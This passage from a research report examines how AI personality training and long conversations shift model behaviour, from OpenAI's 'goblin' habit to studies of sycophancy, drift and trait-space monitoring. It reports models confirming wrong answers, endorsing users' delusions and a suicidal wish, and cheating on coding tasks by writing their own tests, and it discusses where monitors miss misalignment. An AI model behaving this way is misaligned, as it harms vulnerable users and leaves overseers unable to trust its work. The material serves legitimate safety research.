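4. OpenAI reuses some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model learns the habit from those examples too, and produces it even more readily.

The fourth step matters most for the spread, because once a goblin metaphor is in the fine-tuning examples, the model can learn it without the Nerdy reward. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also overused, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

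OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and creature words then became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered these words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had the Nerdy setting. Employees noticed this as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction there not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction didn't change the model's weights, and OpenAI published a command that let users remove it.

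Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* attributes the Nerdy personality's habit of mentioning creatures to a single reward mechanism. That is probably right, but OpenAI didn't report the most direct test, which would be retraining without the Nerdy reward to see whether mentions of goblins still increased. Other rewards may have contributed. OpenAI also says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

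### How far the goblins had spread

The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions. The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3%, so a Nerdy response had, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as a response without that personality.

The habit was less contained than that suggests. Other responses outnumbered Nerdy ones by 39 to 1, so they still included a third of all the goblins.

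The ratio is also compatible with OpenAI's finding that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both groups. For example, if the rate in Nerdy responses tripled from 2 goblins per 100 responses to 6 and the ratio stayed at 78, the rate elsewhere would have tripled from 2 per 7,800 to 6 per 7,800. The first rate would have risen by 4 per 100 and the second by only about 5 per 10,000. A developer who looked only at these absolute increases could easily have concluded that the training had affected only Nerdy responses.

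### A harmless habit or a leaking reward

Many people found the episode funny. Mother Jones reports that Sam Altman joked that GPT-6 would have "extra goblins", and OpenAI says that a single "little goblin" could be harmless, even charming. An assistant that calls an oven a goblin can still give correct advice about cleaning it. On this reading, the case supports the view that tone drift is cosmetic. A conspicuous change of tone went unexplained for months, and the cause turned out to be a reward that favored certain words.

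*the goblins are the paperclips*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, takes the case more seriously. The title refers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which an AI told to maximise paperclips converts every available resource into them. The post argues that the basic mechanism behind such a disaster doesn't require an agent at all, although critics often reply that the disaster itself would require a superintelligent agent making strategic decisions. OpenAI rewarded playfulness in one setting, creature metaphors were an easy way to earn the reward, and the habit spread through shared weights and reused answers. The post accepts that the catastrophic version needs more than OpenAI observed.

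The post's best point is that some leaks are harder to detect than others. Anyone can search for the word "goblin", but there would be no single word to search for if a reward made a model slightly overconfident or changed how it framed ambiguous questions. The post concludes that these less visible leaks are probably much more common than the ones people notice.

The timeline partly supports this. OpenAI measured the rise in November but didn't trace its cause until around March, when GPT-5.5 was already in training. A subtler habit would presumably have taken longer to trace. But we can't estimate how many subtle leaks there are from one conspicuous case, so the claim that they are "much more common" is a guess.

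The goblin case shows that a reward confined to one setting can change a model's answers well outside it. Nothing about shared weights or reused answers limits this spread to vocabulary, so a tendency to flatter could in principle spread in the same way. The alarmed reading goes too far if it takes the case as proof that such a reward changes a model's values everywhere. OpenAI reported no change in values, but it also didn't report any tests of whether the Nerdy reward had made answers less accurate or more agreeable, so the case doesn't show whether values changed.

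The case also complicates the warning view, because the likely cause was a quirk in how a reward scored answers rather than a change of character. But the people who investigated the odd tone found a fault in OpenAI's training process, so there is good reason to investigate an unexplained tic even if it seems unlikely to reflect the model's values.

### When a habit stays in its setting

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, recreated the goblin habit in two small open models by fine-tuning them on answers that all mentioned a goblin. In each training run they used a single system prompt, chosen from a set of 15 that included the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. They then measured how often each model mentioned goblins under its training prompt and under other prompts.

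They hypothesise that a model has a default character that influences its answers under every system prompt. Training under a prompt that brings out a similar character should change the model everywhere, while training under a more distinctive prompt should have a narrower effect. To measure closeness before training, they compared the model's internal activity under each prompt with its activity under no system prompt. They repeated the experiment with sycophancy, short reasoning and cheating on programming tasks. The further a prompt was from the default, the more the trained behaviour was confined to that prompt. The average correlation was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other, so closeness is a useful but far from complete predictor.

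Training the Llama model under the plain prompt "You are a helpful assistant" did little to confine the habit to that prompt. The model mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers with that prompt and 50.5% with other prompts. More distinctive prompts confined the habit much better. Averaged over three of them, the rate was 63.8% with the training prompt and 0.4% with other prompts.

This seems to conflict with OpenAI's experience, since the Nerdy line also confined the habit well in the experiments. Part of the explanation may be that a rate of 0.4%, though low, could still be a large proportional increase if the untrained model hardly ever mentioned goblins.

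The order of training may matter too. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues first taught the goblin habit with no system prompt, then trained it again under the distinctive prompts.

| Training | Goblin rate with the distinctive prompt | Goblin rate elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Distinctive prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt, then distinctive prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

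Much of the 68.0% came from the first stage, but the second stage, which used only distinctive prompts, still raised the rate on other prompts by more than 20 percentage points. Without the first stage, the same training had hardly any effect on other prompts. Once a habit is part of the model's default behaviour, further training in a narrow setting apparently strengthens it everywhere.

OpenAI's feedback loop could have created these conditions. Reused answers would have made goblins part of the model's ordinary behaviour, and the Nerdy reward would then have had a wider effect. This account is plausible but not established, because Zhao and colleagues taught the habit by supervised fine-tuning, while the Nerdy reward worked through reinforcement learning.

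Sycophancy was harder to confine than goblins. The researchers trained models on arithmetic conversations in which the assistant praised the user's correct answers, then tested whether the models would confirm wrong ones. After training under the distinctive prompts, the models confirmed wrong answers 67.1% of the time with the training prompt and 46.1% elsewhere. Some of this may predate the training, since small models often accept a user's mistakes anyway. Even so, the training examples should worry anyone who designs a friendly personality, because a reviewer checking them for false statements would have found none.

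Sycophancy trained under a distinctive prompt also spread further beyond that prompt when the researchers had first trained the model to mention goblins with no system prompt. The gap between the sycophancy rates inside and outside the training setting fell from 20.7 points to 7.4. The effect varied in size between pairs of behaviours, but it suggests that a harmless habit in a model's default voice can make a harmful one harder to contain.

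### A formula for spread between subjects

Developers may also want a trait to stay within one subject. For example, they might train a model to be reassuring about health questions without wanting it to reassure people about their legal problems. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* that the spread of a trait from one subject to another often follows a simple formula.

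The researchers fine-tuned five open models on answers that showed a trait in one subject. One trait was unsafe advice, taught with questions about medicine or extreme sports, and the other was sycophancy, taught with questions about law or medicine. A separate model judged what share of the fine-tuned models' answers showed the trait, both in the trained subject and in new ones such as cooking or finance. The researchers varied the learning rate and other training settings widely, so each trait ranged from very weak to very strong across the models.

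For each pair of subjects, the results fell close to a line:

inverse-normal(*new*) = *a* + *b* × inverse-normal(*trained*)

Here *trained* is the share of answers that show the trait in the trained subject, and *new* is the share in the new subject. The inverse-normal function converts a share into the point on the standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the centre. So 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1, and about 16% becomes −1. The conversion stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a straight line can fit the rates even though they can't exceed 100%.

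The slope *b* is how quickly the trait grows in the new subject as it grows in the trained one. The intercept *a* sets the trait's level in the new subject when its rate in the trained subject is 50%. If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, the two rates are always equal.

Sycophancy came close to that case. If training made a model sycophantic in 90% of its legal answers, the formula would predict that about 90% of its financial answers would be sycophantic too.

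Unsafe advice spread less, and how much it spread depended on which of the model's layers the researchers trained. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and these models had between 28 and 64. The slope for the spread from medicine to do-it-yourself repairs was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three.

To see what these slopes mean, assume that 30% of DIY answers are unsafe when 50% of medical answers are. The 30% is invented, but the slopes come from the study. The inverse-normal of 30% is −0.52, so *a* is −0.52. Now suppose further training raises the unsafe share of medical answers to 90%, which has an inverse-normal of 1.28.

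- With the first three layers trained, the DIY value is −0.52 + 0.63 × 1.28 = 0.28, or about 61% unsafe answers.
- With the last three layers trained, it is −0.52 + 0.37 × 1.28 = −0.05, or about 48%.

Mukherjee and colleagues also compared pairs of models that gave unsafe advice about equally often in the trained subject. When that rate was at least 50%, training only the last layers lowered the rate in new subjects by a median of 28 percentage points. When the trait was weak, the difference was often close to zero.

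Other training choices helped much less. Lower learning rates and shorter training reduced the trait's spread mostly because the model learned less of the trait. Weight decay, a common technique that discourages large weights, hardly changed how far the trait spread relative to how much of it the model learned.

Training only the last layers didn't help with sycophancy, which followed almost the same line whichever layers the researchers trained. They suggest that sycophancy generalises more easily. The form of the questions may be another reason. In the training examples they give, the user states a name and then a mistaken belief, whether the subject is cease-and-desist letters or insulin. A model could learn to agree with any sentence of that form, so a change of subject would make little difference if the test questions follow the same pattern.

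The formula's predictions are fairly rough. When the researchers fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, the typical error was about 10 percentage points for both traits. A developer could use it to predict that a trait will spread widely, but not to tell a rate of 2% from 8%. The developer would also have to measure several trained models in both subjects before using the formula. The study covered only supervised fine-tuning, so nobody knows whether a personality reward like Nerdy's would follow the same kind of line.

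### Designing a personality reward

Developers who train a personality for one setting should measure its effects outside that setting. They could ask the model the same questions at intervals during training, with the setting on, with it off, and with other settings selected. They should check proportional as well as absolute changes, since the goblin habit was easy to miss in absolute terms.

Detecting rare habits requires large tests. If a model used a goblin metaphor in one ordinary answer out of 5,000, a test of 1,000 answers would find none about 82% of the time. OpenAI could draw on ChatGPT's heavy traffic, but a smaller company might never notice such a habit. The tendencies that matter most for safety are often easier to test. A few hundred questions in which the user is confidently wrong would reveal a substantial rise in sycophancy. The questions should cover subjects that the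 personality training never touched, because sycophancy spread so readily in both sets of experiments.

The developer can also check the reward before using it. OpenAI found the cause of the goblins by comparing how its rewards scored different answers to the same task. It could run the same comparison before training to look for words or phrases that earn unusually high scores, without knowing in advance which ones to look for.

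Another precaution is to reward accuracy alongside tone. When OpenAI's models were rewarded for playfulness, they learned to rely on creature metaphors because these were an easy way to score well. Rewarding warmth may similarly teach models to agree with people, since agreeing is an easy way to seem warm. The thumbs-up reward in the April 2025 GPT-4o update seems to have had this effect. A similar problem appeared in the warmth experiment without any reward signal.

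If a developer simply adds its scores for tone and accuracy together, a very charming false answer can outscore a plain accurate one. It would be safer to give credit for tone only when an answer is accurate, or to compare tone only between equally accurate answers. None of the studies described here tested either design.

Some evidence suggests that good conduct can spread as well. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, added a small amount of training that rewarded traits such as honesty, humility about uncertainty and openness to correction. Their model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, including tests of sycophancy and deception, than a model trained with the same amount of computing power. Training these traits only in conversations about health also improved the model's conduct in other subjects.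 Many of the evaluations measure related things, so the 44 improvements aren't independent confirmations. The study also didn't combine these rewards with a personality reward, so it isn't clear that the benefits would persist if the model also had a strong incentive to be charming.

Rewarding accuracy wouldn't have prevented the goblin metaphors, because a silly metaphor can be accurate. To prevent that kind of fault, the developer has to control which of the model's answers it reuses in training. OpenAI's filter for creature words addressed the known problem, but such a filter works only after someone has identified the words, and a crude version would also have removed legitimate mentions of frogs. The developer could instead record which setting produced each answer and keep answers from optional personalities out of its general training data. In OpenAI's case, this would probably have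 slowed the spread without stopping it, because answers written without the Nerdy prompt had picked up the habit too.

Zhao and colleagues found that reusing answers can also help, provided the answers come from before the habit began. They mixed the goblin examples with answers the original model had given with no system prompt. The Llama model trained under "You are a helpful assistant" then mentioned goblins in only 5.4% of answers under other prompts, down from 50.5%, while the rate under its training prompt stayed above 60%. This method requires an older version of the model that the developer knows is free of the habit.

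They also adapted the idea to reinforcement learning by penalising the model for departing from its original answers when there was no system prompt. They tested this on programming problems in which the model could cheat by writing its own test. Without the penalty, the model cheated in 42% to 55% of its answers. With it, the rate was at most 0.2%, and the model kept most of its gains in accuracy. But cheating also disappeared under the prompt used in training. That is the desired result when the behaviour is cheating, but a developer would want a rewarded personality to remain in the setting it was meant for, and nobody has yet shown that the penalty allows this.

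## Does drift during a conversation lead to harmful answers?

Drift within a conversation comes only from the text so far, unlike the goblin metaphors, which spread through training. It usually ends when the user opens a new chat, but a person in crisis may stay in one conversation for hours. Nearly all the evidence that this drift leads to harm comes from emotional and philosophical conversations. Long programming sessions also change how models talk, but nobody has shown that this makes their answers dangerous.

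### Measuring distance from the default character

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces thousands of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. *The Assistant Axis* used activations to measure how far a model had moved from its usual assistant character. The researchers studied three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, in four steps:

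1. They used another model to list 275 roles, such as consultant, gamer, ghost and hive, and to write five system prompts for each.
2. They asked each model the same 240 questions under every prompt, including how it views people who take credit for others' work. This produced 1,200 answers per role.
3. They discarded answers that didn't play the role, then averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get one vector (a list of numbers) for the role.
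4. They did the same for answers the model gave as itself.

The axis is the difference between two averages:

axis = mean(default answers) − mean(vectors for fully played roles)

Each new answer's position along this direction is a single number. A high value means the model's activity resembles its default, and a low value means it resembles the activity behind other characters.

The researchers also looked for the direction along which the roles differed most, without specifying where the assistant was. They found a similar one in all three models. Ghosts and bards were at one end. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other, and the default assistant was near its extreme. The axis reflects character as well as tone, as the persona account of training would predict. The traits "grounded" and "transparent" lie towards the assistant's end, and "dramatic" and "subversive" lie towards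 the other.

To test what the axis does, the researchers shifted the models' activations along it while they answered. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. After a push away from the assistant end, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. When the researchers pushed much harder, Llama and Gemma began to write in mystical, theatrical prose. A large move away from the default character can therefore come with an obvious change of style. But these pushes were artificial and extreme, and the researchers didn't measure how far a model must drift in an ordinary conversation before its style sounds odd.

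### Conversations that moved the models

The drift in therapy-like and philosophical conversations appeared in tests where other AI models played the users. The researchers ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, and repeated them with three different models as the user. The assistant stayed near its default when users asked for checklists, edits or technical explanations. It drifted when users disclosed distress, asked for writing in a distinctive voice, or demanded that it stop hedging about its own nature.

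The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position in its next answer, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. So a model's position seems to depend more on what the user has just said than on gradual drift over the conversation, although the latest message partly reflects everything before it.

A change of subject can also reverse drift. In one conversation, Qwen played an information broker who helped with insider trading, and it consistently answered unethical questions. After several ordinary questions about how to do research, its activity returned to the normal range. In half of the repeated runs, it then refused a request about obtaining a fake passport.

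### From a changed character to a harmful answer

The researchers gave the models each of the 275 roles, asked an unrelated question, and measured where the answer fell on the axis. They then asked one of 440 harmful questions, such as how to run a successful ransomware attack. Models whose first answer fell near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Harmful answers became more common further from that end, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in how often models gave them.

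Much of the rest presumably depended on which character the model played. The demon gave more harmful answers than the angel, though both are about equally far from the assistant. Leaving the default character can therefore lead to harmful conduct, but it doesn't always.

The models in this test had moved because a system prompt told them to play a role, and a model playing a demon may help with ransomware because it is following that prompt. The correlation therefore doesn't show that a model that has moved equally far while comforting someone is equally likely to help with a crime.

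*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), a follow-up in nine languages, found that pushing activity towards the assistant end cut the share of harmful requests that received useful help from 51.1% to 22.9%, while pushing it the other way raised the share to only 57.7%. The second push was weaker, so the comparison isn't exact, but the original study also found only a slight increase when it pushed models away. Keeping a model close to its default seems to prevent more harmful answers than moving it away adds.

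The evidence about natural drift consists mainly of alarming case studies. One simulated user came to believe they were discovering a new theory of AI consciousness and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen, which had hedged at first, told the user, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another conversation, Llama was cautious at first with a user who was becoming attached to it, but later claimed a special bond and eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed these conversations and kept the models' activity from falling below a typical position on the axis, the models gave more careful answers. The same intervention cut harmful answers to role-based attacks by nearly 60% without reducing general ability.

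The replays suggest that the change of character contributed to the harm. But the researchers designed these conversations to provoke worrying behaviour, so the results don't show how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

### Logs from people who were harmed

The same kinds of answer appear in real conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. The researchers chose these users because they reported harm, so the figure doesn't apply to users in general. Most of the messages also came from one model, GPT-4o.

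*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on excerpts from 18 of these users' logs. The researchers gave each model a conversation up to one of the user's messages, had it write the next reply, and checked that reply for behaviour such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic feelings. GPT-5.4 showed the delusion-related behaviours in 15.6% of cases, and the non-reasoning version of Grok 4.20 did so in about 70%. The rate in the original replies was 86.2%, partly because the researchers had selected excerpts that contained these behaviours.

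They then added earlier messages from the same conversations. With 350 more messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A longer history could have this effect just by containing more bad replies for the model to imitate, so they adjusted for how the chatbot had behaved earlier. After the adjustment, 100 extra messages still raised delusion-related behaviour by about 4 percentage points and relationship-related behaviour, such as romantic talk, by about 6, but had no clear effect on sycophancy.

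This is the best evidence that long conversations make recent commercial models less safe. It is weaker evidence about tone, because Moore and colleagues didn't measure whether the replies also sounded different. The earlier replies in each conversation came from another model, usually GPT-4o, and the conversation might never have reached that point with a newer model.

Models can also change in different ways over conversations of the same length. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, had a model play a troubled or conspiratorial user in 20-turn conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5 in ChatGPT. The two models recommended outside help about equally often overall, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the start, while GPT-5 did so increasingly towards the end, when the simulated user probably needed it more. A test that averaged over the whole conversation would have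 missed this difference.

### Personality after hours of programming

Ding and colleagues' ContextEcho study, which compared models' answers after a real programming session with their answers after meaningless filler, measured something narrower. Ding and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score each answer from 0, for a personal claim with no hedging, to 3, for a fully assistant-like answer. They define drift as

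drift = mean score after filler − mean score after the real session

Neither a model's developer nor whether it was built for reasoning predicted how much it drifted. For example, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 averaged 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the session, a drift of 0.83. Anthropic's Opus 4.1 had a drift of −0.05.

Their main score used five programming questions, but they also asked about other subjects. The table shows the average drift for six models that drifted.

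| Subject | Example question | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | What is your name? | 0.09 |
| Experience | Do you ever get tired? | 0.40 |
| Preferences | What's your favorite book? | 0.42 |
| Programming | What kind of code do you find most beautiful? | 0.61 |
| Relationship with the user | Are we friends? | 0.63 |

The models still correctly identified what they were, and 21 of 22 showed no drift on simple factual questions. But they were more likely to talk as if they had tastes, experiences and a relationship with the user. The content of the session hardly mattered, since shuffled or unrelated sessions had about the same effect. Coding agents periodically summarise long histories to save space, but across 169 such summaries, summarising neither removed nor increased the drift on average.

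Current models also differ widely. In tests added in September 2026, drift was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6 Astra. The two smaller figures may mean little, because scores depend on the judge. When five judges scored Claude Sonnet 5 across 57 sessions, its average drift ranged from −0.12 to 0.17, depending on the judge. Opus 5's drift is much larger than the gap between those averages, although only one judge scored it.

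### Effects on the work itself

Ding and colleagues also tested whether the session history affected tasks by asking models for a single command with no introduction or formatting. Four Anthropic models followed this instruction 18 to 53 percentage points less often after a real session than after filler. Models from other companies mostly still complied, though several wrote far longer answers. In a smaller test on Sonnet 4.6, the history had no effect when the instructions specified the exact output, such as a one-word answer.

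A program written to receive only a command may fail if the answer also includes an explanation, which is a problem for developers. But drift in register didn't predict this problem well. Opus 4.1 showed no drift on the programming questions, yet its compliance fell by 18 points and its typical answer was 7 to 10 times as long.

When models with tools continued work from the session, the history seemed to help them choose arguments for the next tool call. Their choices were more accurate after the real session than after an unrelated one. Nearly all the gain came when the next step belonged to the task already under way, probably because the history contained useful file names and error messages. The result was also less certain when the researchers counted missing tool calls as failures. They found no consistent effect on four new tasks.

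None of these tests included harmful requests or users in distress, and Ding and colleagues warn against using their scores to rank models by safety. The study shows that long programming sessions change a model's register and sometimes its formatting, but it is still unknown whether they also weaken its refusals.

### Why the two studies differ

*The Assistant Axis* found only slight drift during programming, perhaps because it tracked answers to programming requests. Ding and colleagues interrupted the programming with personal questions, such as whether the model ever tires of helping with bugs, and those questions resemble the messages that made models drift in *The Assistant Axis*. A programming session may therefore barely change a model's technical answers but make it more forthcoming when someone asks it about itself. The comparison with filler shows that the personal question isn't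 the whole explanation, because both versions of the test included it.

Internal activity and wording can also move in different directions within the same model. Ding and colleagues pushed Qwen 3 32B back towards the assistant end of the axis after a programming session. Its internal position recovered, but its register score fell slightly further. They adjusted only one layer, so a different intervention might have restored the register too. Even so, a model that produces a line about loving Python hasn't necessarily moved into the region where *The Assistant Axis* found more harmful answers.

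### The same tone in different settings

A developer should therefore respond differently to the same change of tone depending on what the user is talking about. For example, an assistant that normally denies having feelings might begin to describe its own tastes and experiences. If this happens while someone is fixing a program, the developer probably only needs to record it and check the format of the output. If the user is distressed, isolated or convinced that the assistant is conscious, the same language could strengthen a dangerous belief. The developer should then test how the model handles delusions, dependence and suicidal thoughts in long conversations, and may need to intervene before the conversation ends.

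The subject of a conversation is a better guide to the risk from drift than the product is. People can raise personal matters in a programming tool, and after programming conversations, average drift was largest on questions about the model's relationship with the user. A developer who exempted all coding assistants would miss users who stop debugging to ask whether the assistant is their friend.

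Drift can also make a model safer, depending on its direction. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models fictional roles, including a vampire and the computer HAL 9000, and tested them over more than 100 rounds. At first, the models in character complied with harmful requests more often than models with no role. As the conversations went on, the characters faded and the models refused more of these requests, approaching the rate of models with no role. When users asked mainly about the character, the models also refused harmless requests more often as the conversation went on.

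A steady tone is weak evidence that an emotional conversation is safe. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) points out that each reply may look benign while the conversation as a whole shows a user's psychosis getting worse. Developers therefore need to assess these conversations as a whole.

Developers can also easily change a model's register during a conversation, but this hasn't been shown to make the model safer. In Ding and colleagues' tests, a short exchange restored the assistant-like manner. The exchange included a reminder that the model has no aesthetic preferences, and the model then, unsurprisingly, stopped naming favourites. The researchers didn't test whether the reminder would stop a model from endorsing a delusion.

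### Measurements still missing

*The Assistant Axis* didn't test any frontier models, and the three models it did test answered without extended reasoning. Outsiders can't repeat the internal measurements on Claude, GPT-6 or Gemini because they don't have access to the activations. The companies that make these models could repeat them and check whether distance from the default is still associated with harmful answers.

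The tests of commercial models have a different gap, which is that none measured both tone and harm. Moore and colleagues measured harmful behaviour, and Ding and colleagues measured register. A change in tone would be useful as a warning only if it came before the harmful answers, and a study that scored both in the same conversations could show whether it does. The models in such a study should also write their own side of the conversation. Ding and colleagues' 23 models all read a session that Claude had helped to write, so the results may partly show how readily other models imitate Claude.

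Such tests should run in the products people use. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o recommended outside help 40 times as often in ChatGPT as through the developer API, which most researchers use. Through the API, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good in August 2025, and the reverse in October, under the same model name. A measurement of drift within one conversation can therefore go out of date when the provider changes the model.

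## How reliably would monitoring tone in production reveal changed values?

Suppose a developer sets up an alarm that compares an assistant's tone before and after each update and fires when it has shifted. The alarm can fire when the model's values have changed (a hit) or when they haven't (a false alarm). It can also stay silent when values have changed (a miss) or when they haven't (a correct silence). Whether anyone should act on the alarm depends on the ratio of hits to false alarms. If changed values are rare, even a fairly good alarm will be wrong most of the times it fires.

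### The arithmetic of false alarms

The numbers in this example are invented, because nobody seems to have measured how often an alarm based on tone catches changed values or fires falsely, even for the testers who felt uneasy before the GPT-4o update of April 2025. In the example, 20 of every 1,000 updates change the model's values for the worse. The alarm fires for 80% of those 20 updates and for 30% of the other 980.

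| | Values changed | Values unchanged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm fires | 16 | 294 | 310 |
| Alarm stays silent | 4 | 686 | 690 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The alarm fires 310 times, and values have changed in only 16 of those cases, or about 5%, so a developer who took every alarm as proof of changed values would usually be wrong. The alarm is still somewhat informative, because the chance of changed values is 2% before anyone checks it, 5% if it fires and 0.6% if it doesn't.

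Suppose each alarm triggers a test of the model's conduct that catches 90% of changed values and wrongly flags 5% of unchanged ones. The test confirms about 14 of the 16 hits and wrongly confirms about 15 of the 294 false alarms. A developer who acts only on updates that fail the test is therefore right about half the time.

The same calculation in odds shows which step does most of the work. The odds of changed values start at 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. An alarm multiplies them by 80/30, which is about 2.7, and a failed test multiplies them by 90/5, which is 18. So

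(1/49) × 2.7 × 18 ≈ 1,

or about even odds. The tone alarm contributes much less than the test.

If alarms blocked releases directly, the developer would hold back 294 harmless updates to stop 16 harmful ones. If each alarm triggered a test instead, and only a failed test blocked the release, the developer would hold back about 15 harmless updates to stop 14 harmful ones. This would require 310 tests, which would miss one or two harmful updates. If the real numbers are similar, a tone alarm should trigger a test rather than block a release directly.

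A developer who could afford to run the test on all 1,000 updates would catch 18 of the 20 harmful ones instead of 14, but would wrongly flag 49 harmless ones instead of 15.

This arithmetic assumes that the alarm and the test make mistakes independently, which may well be false. In the profanity experiment, a judge model scored vulgar but harmless answers as harmful. If the follow-up test used a similar judge, an update that made the assistant swear could trigger both the alarm and the test. If the test wrongly flagged 20% of the false alarms rather than 5%, the developer would be right only about 20% of the time.

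Ignoring deliberate changes of tone would reduce false alarms. If it cut the false-alarm rate from 30% to 5%, and the alarm still caught 16 harmful updates, 25% of its alerts would be correct even without a test. But it would probably catch fewer than 16. When researchers deliberately trained models to be warmer, the models also became less accurate, and this alarm would have missed that.

### Following fine-tuning from inside the model

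The best published detection rates come from a method that doesn't examine tone at all. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, followed four open models of 7 to 9 billion weights through fine-tuning. They tracked seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, acceptance of correction, sycophancy and confidence. For each one they found a trait direction, which is a direction in the model's internal activity that separates answers showing the trait from answers that don't. The method has four steps:

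1. For each trait, the researchers wrote five system prompts that told the model to show it and five that told it to do the opposite. They combined each prompt with the same 30 questions.
2. They recorded the model's activity just before it began to answer, which gave 150 recordings of each kind. The difference between the two averages, scaled to a standard length, is the trait direction.
3. Every ten training steps, they gave the partly trained model 115 neutral prompts and measured how far its average activity had moved along each of the seven directions.
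4. They fitted a statistical model that used those seven numbers to predict how often the language model would give misaligned answers to the questions from the insecure-code study. The monitor raised an alarm if the prediction exceeded 6%.

The researchers fitted the monitor on four kinds of training data and tested it on three others. The test covered 468 checkpoints, or saved copies of a model partway through training. The monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and wrongly flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0%).

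These error rates are excellent, but the share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common dangerous updates are. Nearly half of the checkpoints in the test were dangerous, so 98% of alarms were correct. If only 20 updates in 1,000 were dangerous, the same error rates would produce about 20 correct alarms and 20 false ones, so only half the alarms would be correct. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because all five false alarms came from training runs that later became dangerous. But the checkpoints came from only 36 runs, so the false-alarm rate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4% to 4.4%.

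The amount of drift alone was a poor guide to how often a model gave misaligned answers. Most of the movement in these models lay along one main direction, roughly towards less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. Two Llama models moved equally far along it, but the one trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the one trained on subtle misinformation 29.2% of the time. The seven separate readings did differ between the two models. A tone monitor that reports only how much the voice has changed could easily miss the same kind of difference.

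Nghiem and colleagues also came close to testing tone itself when they replaced their seven traits with verbosity, formality, technicality, humour, concreteness, warmth and creativity, using an otherwise similar procedure. With these traits, the monitor missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, only slightly fewer than the 43.9% it missed with random directions.

This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to infer values from tone, but it doesn't test tone directly. The monitor measured internal activity while the model processed neutral prompts, and nobody scored how the answers sounded. A person reading whole answers might notice more than those seven directions capture, or less.

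The monitor rarely gave advance warning. In 24 runs that became dangerous, it fired before the model's answers crossed the 6% threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. However, after the initial work of calibration, each check takes much less work than questioning the model at length. Nghiem and colleagues recommend using the monitor to trigger behavioural tests, and the arithmetic also supports using a tone alarm this way.

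The monitor also works best close to the conditions the researchers calibrated it for. They had used a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. When they retrained all of the weights instead, the monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. On a larger Qwen model, it missed all of them before recalibration and 16.4% after. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began, and recalibration didn't fix this. That could be a serious limitation for a company that builds each version on the last, because if one bad version gets through, the monitor may not work properly on the next.

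### What reasoning can hide

Kaplan measured conduct directly by asking the model questions and having another model classify its answers. One set of 30 questions, each asked in six paraphrases, tested self-interest by checking whether the model declines resources, access or autonomy that its task doesn't require. Other sets tested whether the model accepts being stopped or modified, and whether it refuses harmful requests.

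Kaplan measured the noise by having every version of a model answer every question twice. On self-interest, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The statistical test wrongly reported a difference in two of 40 such comparisons, the number expected by chance at the usual 5% level.

Kaplan then deliberately caused drift by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason in writing before it answers, on 6,000 medical questions and answers. The share of subtly harmful answers varied from none to all across versions of the model. He compared each version with the one trained only on correct advice, to separate the effect of harmful content from that of fine-tuning itself. The table shows the change in how often the model gave the aligned answer on self-interest, and how often it gave harmful advice on new medical questions.

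| Harmful share of training data | Self-interest, reasoning on (points) | Self-interest, reasoning off (points) | Harmful medical advice, reasoning on | Harmful medical advice, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% |
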